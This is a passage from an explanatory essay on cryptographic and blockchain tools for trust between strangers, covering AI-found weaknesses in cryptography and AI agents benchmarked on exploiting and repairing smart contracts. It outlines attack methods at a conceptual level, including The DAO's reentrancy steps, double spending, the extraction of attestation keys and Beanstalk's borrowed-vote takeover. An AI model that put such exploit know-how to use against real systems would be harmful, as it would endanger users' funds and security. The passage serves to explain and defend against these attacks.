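A cheat who does not know the secret can prepare an answer for heads or for tails but not both, because anyone with both answers could divide one by the other to get the secret. The cheat therefore has a one-half chance of passing each round. The chance of passing *k* rounds is (1/2)^*k*, or about one in a thousand for 10 rounds, one in a million for 20 and one in a trillion for 40.

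The buyer learns nothing about the secret, because she sees only a random number or the secret multiplied by a random number. She could find the secret by trial and error if the modulus were 33, but not if it had 600 digits.

The prover often replaces the coin tosses with a hash of its own messages, so anyone can check the proof later without taking part. A cheating prover can then retry in private until the hash gives a favorable result. At a million attempts a second, it could fake a 20-round proof in about a second, so such proofs need a far smaller chance of error.

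Cryptographers have extended the idea to almost any statement about data, including statements about what an AI model computed. For example, the yard's bank could sign a statement of the yard's balance, and the yard could prove that the signed figure exceeds 5 million dollars without revealing it. The buyer would then know that the bank had signed a figure above 5 million dollars, but the proof would be just as valid if the bank had lied about the balance.

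### Computing together on private data

The buyer may also want to know how much the yard already owes. The yard's three lenders are willing to reveal the total but not their individual loans, which are 4, 7 and 10 million dollars. Each lender splits its figure into three random-looking shares whose sum ends in that figure, written as two digits (04, 07 or 10). It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two lenders.

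| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A, owed 4 | 61 | 88 | 55 |
| Lender B, owed 7 | 23 | 40 | 44 |
| Lender C, owed 10 | 90 | 5 | 15 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 74 | 33 | 14 |

Each lender announces the sum of the shares it holds. The three sums add up to 121, and the last two digits give the total debt, 21 million. No lender has seen another's loan, only shares that could belong to any amount. But if A and B tell each other their loans, they can subtract both from the total to find C's. No method can prevent this, because the total and any two loans determine the third.

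With more messages, the parties can also multiply and compare hidden numbers, which is enough to compute anything. Danish beet farmers used such a system in January 2008 to trade contracts with Danisco, the country's only sugar processor. They did not want Danisco to see their bids, which would have shown how cheaply they could grow beet. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* describes how three computers found the market price together, one run by Danisco, one by the farmers' association and one by the researchers. The farmers still had to trust the three operators not to pool their data, but that was much easier than trusting Danisco alone.

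### Trusting a chip

These methods can be slow for large computations. Hardware attestation is faster but requires trusting the chip maker, which puts a secret signing key inside each chip. When someone loads a program into a protected part of the chip, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash. A distant user checks the signature against the maker's public key and compares the hash with that of the program she expected.

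In principle, she can then run her program on someone else's computer without letting its owner see her data. *The Transformer and the Hash* presents this as a way to take most of the control over data and software away from the owners of data centres. But it notes that an owner can still install a physical backdoor or refuse to run the program.

With a hash commitment, the user relies on a mathematical problem that anyone may study. With attestation, she relies on a company such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia to design the chip well and keep its keys safe, and on whoever has the machine not to tamper with it. Several recent findings show how much depends on this:

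- In *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester and colleagues defeated the protections of Intel and AMD server chips with a $50 device placed between the processor and its memory.
- In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one.
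- In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let whoever ran a server interfere with a customer's protected program using software alone. AMD issued a fix.

Intel and AMD reply that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks. That limit is reasonable when a hospital rents computers from a large cloud company, which would have a lot to lose if its staff tampered with them. Attestation is much less reassuring when the computer belongs to a stranger who would profit from cheating, which is also when users need it most.

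### Can technology replace the people in the middle?

The best-known argument for using these tools to remove intermediaries comes from the computer scientist Nick Szabo's 2001 essay *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*. Szabo argued that building and guarding a trusted third party often costs more than the rest of the system, yet engineers add one to a design as if it were free and reliable. If the third party turns dishonest, or is hacked or coerced, everyone who relies on it is exposed at once.

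The companies that vouch for websites' public keys are a good example. In 2011, a hacker broke into one of them, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, and issued false certificates for Google, which attackers used to spy on people in Iran. Szabo's warning was right, but browsers still rely on such companies, because a buyer on another continent needs a way to learn which key belongs to the shipyard.

Szabo later argued, in *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* (2017), that human minds and institutions limit how many people can cooperate. We can get to know only so many people, and lawyers and auditors are expensive. Because computing is cheap, he thought it worth using a lot of it to make people less vulnerable to each other and to intermediaries, so that many more strangers could deal safely. *Cryptography scales trust* makes a similar argument but concedes that trust is still needed and only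 moves to another part of the system, where it can cover more people. When you visit your bank's website, you have to trust the key that signed the page, but not every computer that passed it along.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objects to calling all of this trust. *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2023) distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is confidence in someone's intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers will behave predictably. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technology support social trust. A passenger does not know whether an Uber driver is kind, but both know that the company is tracking them. Schneier agrees with Szabo that such systems let many more strangers cooperate. But he thinks creating social trust is the government's job, through measures such as contract law and safety codes, and warns that people often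 rely on a powerful company only because they have no choice.

The distinction weakens Szabo's argument less than it might seem to, because distant traders mostly need predictable behaviour and can do without friendship. The merchant in Fustat would have accepted an unpleasant agent who reported the right price. Schneier's point about law is harder to answer. The buyer cannot use a proof to check whether the yard's welders are careful, and if the ship leaks she will need an inspector and perhaps an arbitrator. Cryptography can much more easily replace an intermediary who only checks and passes on data than one who has to judge what happened in the world.

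### Lost and stolen keys

Even when the mathematics works, someone has to keep the keys safe. *Cryptography scales trust* quotes the security engineer Lea Kissner, who describes cryptography as "a tool for turning lots of different problems into key management problems". A thief with the yard's private key can sign offers that look exactly like the yard's own. If the yard loses the key, nobody can recreate it.

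One remedy is to split control among several keys. Suppose that in any year each key has a 2% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen. If the yard has three keys and any two can sign, it loses control only if at least two are lost, and the chance of that is about 0.12%. A thief would also need two keys, and the chance of at least two being stolen is about 0.03%. These figures assume that the keys fail independently, but three keys in the same office could all burn in one fire.

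Many people would rather pay a company to hold their keys, just as they expect a bank to replace a forgotten password. That brings back Szabo's trusted third party, who can lose the keys, misuse them or obey an order to freeze an account. People are still freer than if they had to use a custodian, since they can change custodians, divide their keys among several or keep their own. But if nearly everyone chooses the same few companies, those companies will have a lot of power over them.

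### What AI has found

Trying every possible key takes more computing than anyone will ever have, so the largest computers have given their owners little advantage against good cryptography. A better mathematical method can change that, and AI has begun to find such methods.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, had found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that an attacker can find a secret key for the smallest test version in about 2^38 operations instead of 2^64, or 67 million times less work. Human experts had studied HAWK for two years without noticing the weakness. Its designers withdrew it, so the discovery came in time to protect people who might have used it.

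On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's new standards for encryption (ML-KEM) and signatures (ML-DSA). An internal Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice problems. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the standards' lowest security levels. A panel of cryptographers called it "galactic", meaning better in theory but far too slow to use. The panel's statement, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), adds that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for simpler lattices.

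A third discovery is more serious because it affects cryptography in use now. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies did not name the schemes, but said NIST's new standards were unaffected.

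Cryptographers tried to work out the rest. The NSA had told operators of classified systems to list every use of certain methods, and Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that these included the most common 256-bit elliptic curves but not larger curves or RSA. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's older guidance had already required larger curves or RSA. Later reporting supports Valsorda's conclusion. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, writes that the New York Times' sources said the flaw affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer.

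Nobody outside a small group knows how bad the flaw is. Cryptographers call a scheme broken if an attack takes fewer steps than expected, even when the attack is still impractical. A 256-bit curve should take about 2^128 steps to break. If the new method took 2^100, the curve would count as broken, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need 40,000 years to break it.

| Mathematical basis | Tools that use it | Position in early December 2026 |
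|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Many signatures, including some chips' attestations | Probably weakened, by an unknown amount |
| Curves with "pairings" | Many compact zero-knowledge proofs | On the NSA's list, no published break |
| Factoring (RSA) | Many older signatures | Not on the NSA's list |
| Structured lattices | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | New attack, far too slow to use |
| Hash functions | Commitments, some signatures and zero-knowledge proofs | No reported weakness |

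The lenders' shares do not appear in the table because they hide the loans by pure randomness, which no mathematical discovery can undo.

### What cryptographers expect

Most expect the attacks to improve and want to replace the old schemes quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's haste because the replacements are relatively new. CIRG recommends combining two schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme that fails.

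About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually combined with an older method. But the most widely available combination uses one of the curves that Valsorda suspects, so if he is right, its safety now depends mostly on ML-KEM. Signatures are further behind, because a system stays vulnerable as long as it accepts any of the old ones.

AI can therefore strengthen cryptography in the long run by exposing weak schemes before criminals find them, but in the meantime it can give a few organisations a great deal of power. Whoever first finds a flaw in such a scheme and keeps it secret might read messages or forge signatures that everyone else believes are safe. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the flaw they found. This helped defenders, but it also let two companies and one government decide what everyone else could know.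 Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and asks whether the NSA had already known about the flaw and exploited it. There is no public evidence that it had. According to Tangermann, the NSA is now considering restricting AI companies' cryptographic research, which could keep dangerous methods from criminals but would also leave fewer people able to check whether the public's cryptography is sound.

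Quantum computers are the other threat to today's signatures. A large enough one could break RSA and elliptic curves of every practical size, though nobody has built one yet. Spies can already store encrypted messages and wait for such a machine. Signatures seem safer if they are checked soon after signing, since a forger would need the machine by then, but long contracts are still at risk. If the yard signs a twenty-year maintenance contract today and someone breaks the scheme in ten years, the yard could claim that the buyer had forged its signature and backdated the contract. To prove otherwise, the buyer would need a record, made before the break, that neither of them could have altered since.

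## Blockchains: a shared record without a record keeper

A *blockchain* is a record that many parties keep in identical copies by following a common rule for adding to it. Two parties who distrust each other can use one to keep a record that neither can alter. If the shipyard and its buyer put the hash of their maintenance contract on a blockchain, neither can later backdate a different contract. But people designed blockchains mainly to move money, which is harder because everyone has to agree on which payment came first.

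### Spending the same coin twice

Suppose Amina owns a digital coin and signs a message giving it to Ben for a bicycle. A minute later she signs another, giving the same coin to Carla for a phone. Both signatures are genuine, and neither Ben nor Carla can tell from a signature whether Amina had already spent the coin. Spending the same coin twice is called *double spending*. Amina couldn't do this with a banknote, because she would no longer have it after giving it to Ben.

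A bank stops people from spending the same money twice by keeping a single list of who owns what and refusing the second payment. Everyone depends on the bank, which can freeze accounts, reverse payments or go bankrupt. In the 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, Satoshi Nakamoto, whose real identity nobody has established, proposed a way to do without it. Nakamoto reasoned that the recipient of a payment can rule out an earlier payment of the same money only by knowing about every payment, so all payments have to be public and users have to agree on their order.

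A simple vote would not settle the order of transactions, since one person on the internet can pretend to be many people. Nakamoto instead weighted votes by computing power, which is much harder to fake.

### Proof of work

In Bitcoin, the people who add to the record are called miners. A payment goes through these steps:

1. Amina signs the payment and sends it to the network.
2. Each miner gathers recent payments into a block, together with the hash of the previous block.
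3. The miner adds an arbitrary number, hashes the block, and tries other numbers until the hash begins with enough zeros.
4. Whoever succeeds sends the block to everyone else. They check the hash, and check that nobody in the block is spending a coin twice.
5. Miners accept the block by building the next one on top of it. If two miners succeed at about the same time, the others switch to whichever chain becomes longer.
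6. The successful miner receives new coins and the fees that users paid.

Each extra binary zero doubles the average number of attempts. Finding a hash with 20 of them takes about a million attempts, while checking it takes one. The software adjusts the difficulty so that the whole network finds a block about every ten minutes.

Since every block contains the hash of the one before, changing an old payment means redoing the work for its block and all later ones. An attacker must also overtake the honest miners, who keep adding blocks. Suppose Amina controls a share *q* of the computing power and the honest miners control *p* = 1 − *q*. If she is *z* blocks behind and *q* is smaller than *p*, her chance of ever catching up is

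(*q*/*p*)^*z*.

With 10% of the computing power and five blocks to make up, Amina's chance of catching up is (1/9)^5, or about one in 59,000. But after she pays Ben, she could use the time he spends waiting for more blocks to build a secret chain in which she keeps the coin. Ben cannot know how far behind she is, so Nakamoto averaged over the number of blocks she might have found by then.

| Blocks added after the payment's own block | Attacker with 10% of computing power | Attacker with 30% |
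|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 4.2% |

To get the risk below 0.1%, Ben has to wait for five blocks (about 50 minutes) if the attacker has 10%, 24 blocks (four hours) if the attacker has 30%, and 340 blocks (more than two days) if the attacker has 45%. The true risks are somewhat higher, because Nakamoto assumed that honest miners find blocks at exactly the average rate. Allowing for luck raises the 10% attacker's chance after five blocks from 0.09% to about 0.18%.

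An attacker with at least half the computing power eventually succeeds however long Ben waits. Even then, Amina could only take back her own payments. She could not spend other people's coins or create coins from nothing, because honest users would reject the block. Nakamoto also argued that such an attacker would earn more by mining honestly than by ruining the currency. That gives a greedy attacker good reason to behave, but it would not deter a government that wanted to destroy the currency or a trader who had bet on its collapse.

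### Proof of stake

Proof of work uses a lot of electricity. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for running programs, replaced it with *proof of stake* in September 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99%. Under proof of stake, the people who add blocks are called validators, and the weight of their votes depends on how much of the currency they have locked up as a deposit. Becoming a validator on Ethereum requires a deposit of at least 32 ether, its currency. Every twelve seconds the software picks a validator at random to propose a block, and other validators vote on it. Once validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for a block, it becomes final.

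Suppose Ethereum has 90 validators with equal deposits, and an attacker tries to make two conflicting blocks final. Each block needs 60 votes, or 120 in all, so at least 30 validators must have voted for both. Their signatures prove it, and the software takes their deposits. Someone who attacks Bitcoin, by contrast, still owns the mining machines afterwards.

Both systems depend on no coalition holding too large a share. In Bitcoin, honest miners need more than half of the computing power. In Ethereum, a coalition with a third of the stake can stop new blocks from becoming final, one with more than half can keep other people's payments out, and one with two-thirds can finalise whichever valid blocks it likes. The mathematics does not guarantee that shares stay below these limits.

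An honest majority also cannot protect users if the signature scheme fails. Bitcoin and Ethereum both use a 256-bit elliptic curve to verify who may spend a coin. If the weakness that AI companies recently disclosed affects this curve, someone who knew the method might be able to sign away other people's coins, and honest miners would record the theft as a valid payment. A bank's managers could order a new signature scheme, but a blockchain's users have to agree on new software, and then each owner has to move their own coins.

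### A sale between two strangers

Ethereum can also run a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and releases them when its conditions are met. In principle, this solves the builder and homeowner's problem, because neither has to pay or work first and trust the other to follow through.

Suppose a buyer in Nairobi wants a machine that is worth 140 to her and costs a seller in Busan 60 to supply. They agree on a price of 100. The buyer pays the 100 into the contract and each of them adds a deposit of 100, so the contract holds 300. Nobody can withdraw the money until the buyer confirms that the machine has arrived. The contract then returns both deposits and pays the seller the price.

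| What happens | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seller ships, buyer confirms | 40 | 40 |
| Seller ships, buyer never confirms | −60 | −160 |
| Seller does not ship, buyer never confirms | −200 | −100 |
| Seller does not ship, buyer confirms anyway | −100 | 100 |

If the machine arrives, the buyer gains 100 by confirming, so she has no reason to withhold confirmation. But she also gains 100 by confirming if it never arrives, because she gets her deposit back. A seller who expects her to confirm either way will keep the machine and make 100 instead of 40.

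The deposits therefore work only if the seller thinks the buyer might be angry enough to lose another 100 rather than reward a thief. If he puts the chance that she will give in at *c*, he expects to make 200*c* − 100 by cheating. That is less than the 40 he would make honestly as long as *c* is below 70%, so a chance of spite above 30% is enough to keep him honest. The buyer could also refuse to confirm until the seller pays her extra.

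Changing the default only changes which party can gain by cheating. If the contract pays the seller automatically after 30 days, he has no reason to ship the machine. If it refunds the buyer, she has no reason to admit that the machine arrived.

They need an *oracle*, which supplies a smart contract with facts from outside the blockchain. Suppose the contract relies on the delivery company's report and pays all 300 to the buyer if nothing arrives. The seller then gains 40 by shipping and loses 100 by not shipping. But he would pay the delivery company a bribe of up to 60, which is what the machine costs him, to report a delivery that never happened. The arrangement therefore works only if the company values its honest business more than the bribe. The company's report also covers only the box, so someone else would have to say whether the machine inside works.

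Several oracles are safer than one. If each of five has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.1%. The risk can be much higher if all five copy the same delivery company's tracking page, because one false entry there would mislead them all.

A smart contract needs no oracle when everything in the deal is on the blockchain. Two people can swap one digital currency for another in a single transaction that completes either both transfers or neither, so no one can take the other person's currency without handing over their own. Houses and ships are different, because courts and police control who gets to use them. If a seller transfers a digital token that represents a house and then refuses to move out, no program can evict him. If a thief steals the buyer's key and takes the token, a court may still decide that the buyer owns the house.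 The token helps only as far as the legal authorities agree to follow the blockchain.

### The DAO

Programs also execute their code exactly as written, even when the result is something nobody intended. The most famous case is The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum that raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016. A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a group whose members vote on decisions that smart contracts then carry out. Under the fund's terms, the code prevailed over any description that differed from it. Supporters called this principle "code is law".

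On 17 June 2016, someone used a mistake in the order of the instructions to take 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. In simplified form, it worked like this:

1. The attacker, who had 10 ether in the fund, asked to withdraw them.
2. The fund's program checked the attacker's balance, which was 10, and sent 10 ether.
3. The payment set off a program belonging to the attacker, which at once asked for another withdrawal.
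4. The fund had not yet reduced the balance, so its program found 10 again and sent another 10.

The attacker repeated this many times. Reducing the balance before sending the money would have prevented it.

Under "code is law", the attacker had arguably done nothing wrong, and someone claiming to be the attacker said so in an anonymous message. Most Ethereum users disagreed. By luck, the fund's rules kept the money in a separate account for several weeks, which left time to argue. On 20 July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll beforehand, with votes weighted by ether held, about 87% of the vote was in favour, but that represented only about 5% of all ether. Those who objected kept running the old software, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic.

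The reversal showed that people could overrule the code if enough of them agreed. The decision was much more dispersed than a bank's, because no court or company could have ordered it and dissenters could leave with their coins. But it was not neutral, because The DAO held about 14% of all ether and so a large part of the community had money at stake. In November 2017, an accident froze about 500,000 ether in another set of contracts. The owners asked for a similar rescue and did not get one, and someone with a small claim can expect even less help.

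### Can AI find the flaws first?

Faulty smart contracts are still common. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 thefts from such contracts between 2020 and 2026, worth $1.1 billion in total. Half of the thefts brought in less than about $49,000, while the largest brought in $513 million. In 2023, an attacker made $8.6 million because a company called SafeMoon had left out a check on who could destroy its tokens, which let anyone destroy anyone else's.

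Researchers gave AI agents copies of blockchains as they were just before real thefts, and set them three tasks. The best agent overall, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 37.5% for finding the flaw and 43.7% for exploiting it when told where it was. On 200 contracts, it would have stolen $57.4 million, at an average cost of $2.39 per contract. Since the thefts were public, some may have appeared in the models' training data.

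The agent did worst at repairs. It stopped the original attack in 48% of cases, but only 23% of its repairs also let ordinary users' transactions go through. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 99% of the attacks but preserved normal use in only 1% of cases.

An earlier test, EVMbench, reached a different conclusion about the hardest step. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that EVMbench used 120 flaws from public code reviews and found that discovering flaws held agents back more than repairing them did. The two results are compatible because EVMbench judged repairs with a project's own tests, while Huang and colleagues replayed real users' transactions, and it is harder to write a repair that keeps all of those transactions working.

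Newer AI models find more flaws. *AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, November 2026) describes a test at Dedaub, a company that reviews smart contracts. Dedaub had AI agents examine the code from eight of its old reviews, in which its staff had found 61 serious flaws. Between them, the agents found 32 of these, including 6 of the 8 most critical but only 15 of the 39 least severe. They also found 16 serious flaws that the staff had missed. On the six projects written in Solidity, the most common language for smart contracts, the typical agent found 45% of the flaws, up from 23% in June.

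Dedaub has an interest in showing that clients still need people, but it also published results that reflect well on AI. Mansouri is right that finding one flaw in any contract, which is all a thief needs, is easier than finding every flaw in a particular contract. The thief can usually keep the money because nobody can reverse the payment.

Cheap AI should still help careful developers, who can look for flaws before thieves see the code. Dedaub paid $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code for a single request to a leading model. Contracts already in use are harder to protect. Of the 541 that Huang and colleagues collected, 388 lacked the usual mechanism for replacing faulty code. Developers can include that mechanism, but whoever controls it can also change the contract's terms for everyone who uses it.

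### Proofs that the code is correct

A better safeguard would be a proof that a program has no flaw of a given kind. Anyone could check the proof by computer without trusting the programmer. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries and found old bugs in the process.

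The proofs cover a limited set of errors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that 239 test programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a computer. The proofs were for ordinary libraries, not smart contracts. Smart contracts usually fail in other ways, and one can pay the wrong person without crashing. In Huang and colleagues' collection, 32% of the flaws were accounting errors and 23% let attackers manipulate a price.

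To rule out such errors, someone has to state exactly what the contract should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that a checked proof shows only that a statement follows from certain definitions and assumptions. It does not show that these describe the real program, or that the statement is what people wanted. In one example, an AI model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The model made *x* a whole number, and because no whole number satisfies the first equation, the false claim became provable.

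The DAO could have failed in the same way even with a perfect proof that its code met its specification. Its programmers might have proved that the fund never pays out more than a member's recorded balance, which was true of each payment the attacker received. They needed to prove that a member's payments never *add up* to more than that member's share, and somebody has to think of that requirement. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of verification, but the example supports their point that writing the specification is now the hard part. AI has made it much easier to prove that code meets a specification, and strangers can benefit if they can read the specification and agree that it says what they mean.

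### Do the networks stay dispersed?

Anyone may join Bitcoin or Ethereum, but a few participants can still dominate them. The economic argument that this will happen is a version of the returns-to-scale argument about AI. A miner with twice as many machines earns twice as much but spends less than twice as much to run them. Larger miners therefore make more profit per machine, can expand faster, and end up with most of the network.

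Suppose a machine costs $3,000 and earns $10 a day. A small miner spends $9 a day to run each one, while a large miner with cheaper electricity and its own repair staff spends $7. If both spend all their profits on new machines, the small miner can add about 12% a year and the large one about 37%. As the network grows, each machine's share of the rewards shrinks. When earnings fall to $8 a day, the small miner has to shut down, while the large one still makes a profit. The argument is strong as long as the cost per machine keeps falling as miners grow, but it weakens if the cheapest electricity comes in small amounts at scattered sites.

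Small miners also have a reason to join forces. Miners together find about 52,560 blocks a year, so one with 1/500,000 of the network's computing power would wait nine or ten years, on average, for a reward. To avoid this wait, miners join pools, which combine their work and pay each a steady share. In one week of October 2024, three pools (AntPool, ViaBTC and F2Pool) together had more than half of Bitcoin's computing power.

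That would be enough for an attack if all three cooperated, but a pool has less power than its share suggests, because it does not own most of the machines in it. When a pool called GHash.io briefly reached half the total in June 2014, some members left, and it promised to stay below 40%. Members can switch pools within minutes if they notice something wrong, but an attack might succeed before they do.

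### Staking and block building

In proof of stake, if everyone earns 3% a year and reinvests it, everyone's share stays the same. Size still matters because running a validator has fixed costs. Someone with 32 ether earns 0.96 a year, and keeps 0.66 if the computer costs 0.3 ether a year to run. A staking company that charges 10% of earnings would leave the same person with 0.86. Someone with 320 ether would keep 9.3 alone and 8.6 through the company. Small holders therefore do better with a company, while growing beyond a few hundred ether brings little further advantage.

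The largest staking provider is Lido, which gives customers a token they can sell while their ether stays locked up. The token becomes more useful as more places accept it, which gives Lido an advantage unrelated to the cost of computers. In 2024 Lido held 31.7% of all staked ether, close to the one-third share that could stop blocks from becoming final. The exchange Coinbase held about 14%.

Buterin argues in *Balance of power* that Lido, by then down to about 24% of the stake, is less worrying than it looks because it is not a single actor. Dozens of separate operators run its validators, and people who stake through it can block decisions by its governing DAO. This is a good answer to the fear that one manager could misuse a quarter of the stake, but a weaker one to the risk of mistakes the operators might share, for example if many run the same faulty software. In October 2024, two programs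 ran about 82% of the part of Ethereum that carries out transactions. Still, Lido's share fell by about a quarter between the two estimates, which is evidence against the idea that the largest provider must always grow.

Block building may be the most concentrated part of Ethereum. When it is a validator's turn to propose a block, it usually buys one from a specialist builder, who chooses and orders the transactions to profit from them, for instance by buying just before a large order raises the price. A builder who makes more money can pay validators more and so win more blocks, which attracts more customers who want their transactions to go through quickly. In the month before October 2024, one builder, beaverbuild, produced almost half of all blocks.

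A block builder cannot steal coins, but it can leave a transaction out. If one builder makes half of all blocks and refuses someone's payment, while the others accept it, the chance that the payment is still waiting after ten blocks (two minutes) is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. If the refusing builders made 95% of blocks, it would take 135 blocks (27 minutes) for the chance to fall that low. A small number of independent builders can therefore keep a network open to everyone, though even a short delay can be expensive for someone trying to sell in a falling market.

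### Who votes in a decentralised organisation?

DAOs usually give each token one vote, so people can buy control. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on DAO governance. It cites a study of 342 DAOs by Cong and co-authors, which defined a large voter as one with more than 5% of the votes cast on a proposal. Large voters had 76.2% of the voting power. Average turnout was 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary companies.

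The 5% threshold makes small organisations look more concentrated than they are. If ten people vote with an equal say, each has 10% and counts as large. Kitzler and co-authors avoid this problem in a study of 872 DAOs by checking whether insiders, such as founders and developers, could decide votes by themselves. On average they could in 7.5% of the organisations, or about 66. So insiders don't control most DAOs outright, but a small minority of members decides most votes.

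Tradable votes also create a danger that elections do not have. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed enough money to get a controlling vote in a DAO called Beanstalk, approved a proposal that emptied its funds, and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. Beanstalk lost $182 million even though its code had counted the votes correctly.

### What a blockchain adds to medieval enforcement

Blockchains meet some of the requirements of medieval private enforcement much better than letters and gossip did, but others hardly at all.

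| Requirement | What a blockchain supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A key that proves two messages have the same sender | A cheat can make a new key for nothing |
| Record of conduct | A complete, public record of payments and votes | Anything that happened elsewhere, unless an oracle reports it |
| News of cheating | Anyone can read the record within minutes | Someone must recognise that a valid payment was a fraud |
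| Penalty | The program can take a deposit automatically | It can take nothing beyond the deposit |
| Limit on size | Strangers need not know each other or share a language | Bitcoin records only about seven payments a second |

Identity is the most important gap, because a cheat can escape a boycott by taking a new name. Nakamoto even advised users to make a new key for every payment to protect their privacy.

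Deposits make up for this. An anonymous seller who would lose a deposit of 100 by cheating has as much reason to be honest as an agent who would lose future income worth 100, as long as someone reliable can report what he did. Deposits therefore let newcomers with nobody to vouch for them trade on the same terms as anyone else.

Sellers need to have the money for a deposit, though. A seller with savings of 1,000 can guarantee ten sales at a time with deposits of 100, while one with savings of 50 can't guarantee any. Deposits therefore favour people who are rich to begin with. The poorer seller could borrow the deposit, but an anonymous borrower can disappear with the loan, so the lender would want to know who the borrower is.

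## Training and running AI without a single owner

Some developers use blockchains and deposits to pay strangers for lending their computers to a shared project, such as training an AI model. If enough people joined, a leading model might not need an owner with billions of dollars. In *Counterweights and Complementarities*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) agree with Chris Dixon that blockchains are a counterweight to AI, though they accept that using one does not guarantee decentralisation.

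People could disperse the computing power, the data, the trained model or its use, but dispersing one does not disperse the others. For example, one company can train a model across its own data centres in several regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes this as a way around local electricity shortages, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers have already trained several leading models this way. Volunteers who want to train a model without a central owner need the same technical advance, a way for distant computers to exchange much less data.

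### Why training needs fast connections

When many computers train a model together, each usually works on different text and calculates how every parameter should change. They must combine their results before the next step, or their copies of the model will no longer match. Special cables make this quick inside a data centre. Over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, training a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

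In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each computer takes up to 500 steps alone before sharing the total change. Later methods also compress what the computers share. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how one of them, SparseLoCo, trained a model with 72 billion parameters:

1. Every participant starts with the same model and takes 30 steps on its own text.
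2. It works out how much each parameter has changed in total.
3. From every block of 4,096 parameters, it picks the 64 largest changes. It rounds each to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to show which parameter it belongs to.
4. It saves what it left out and adds most of that to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent.
5. Everyone downloads the selected changes, averages them and updates the model.

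The table shows how much data each participant has to send for every 30 steps, if an uncompressed change takes up four bytes.

| What participants share | Data sent | Time to send at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every change, after each step | 8,640 gigabytes | 19 hours |
| Every change, once in 30 steps | 288 gigabytes | 38 minutes |
| 64 changes in 4,096, once in 30 steps | 2 gigabytes | 16 seconds |

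The 30 steps took 20 minutes. Participants then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging data, including downloading everyone else's changes, so their computers were training about 94% of the time.

Infrequent sharing makes training less efficient, because each computer works from an outdated model between updates. Epoch AI reports that going from one DiLoCo participant to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, *N* participants would need 1.5^(log₈ *N*) times as much computing power as a data centre. For 10,000 participants that is about six times as much, though this is a long extrapolation from small tests.

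### Letting home computers take part

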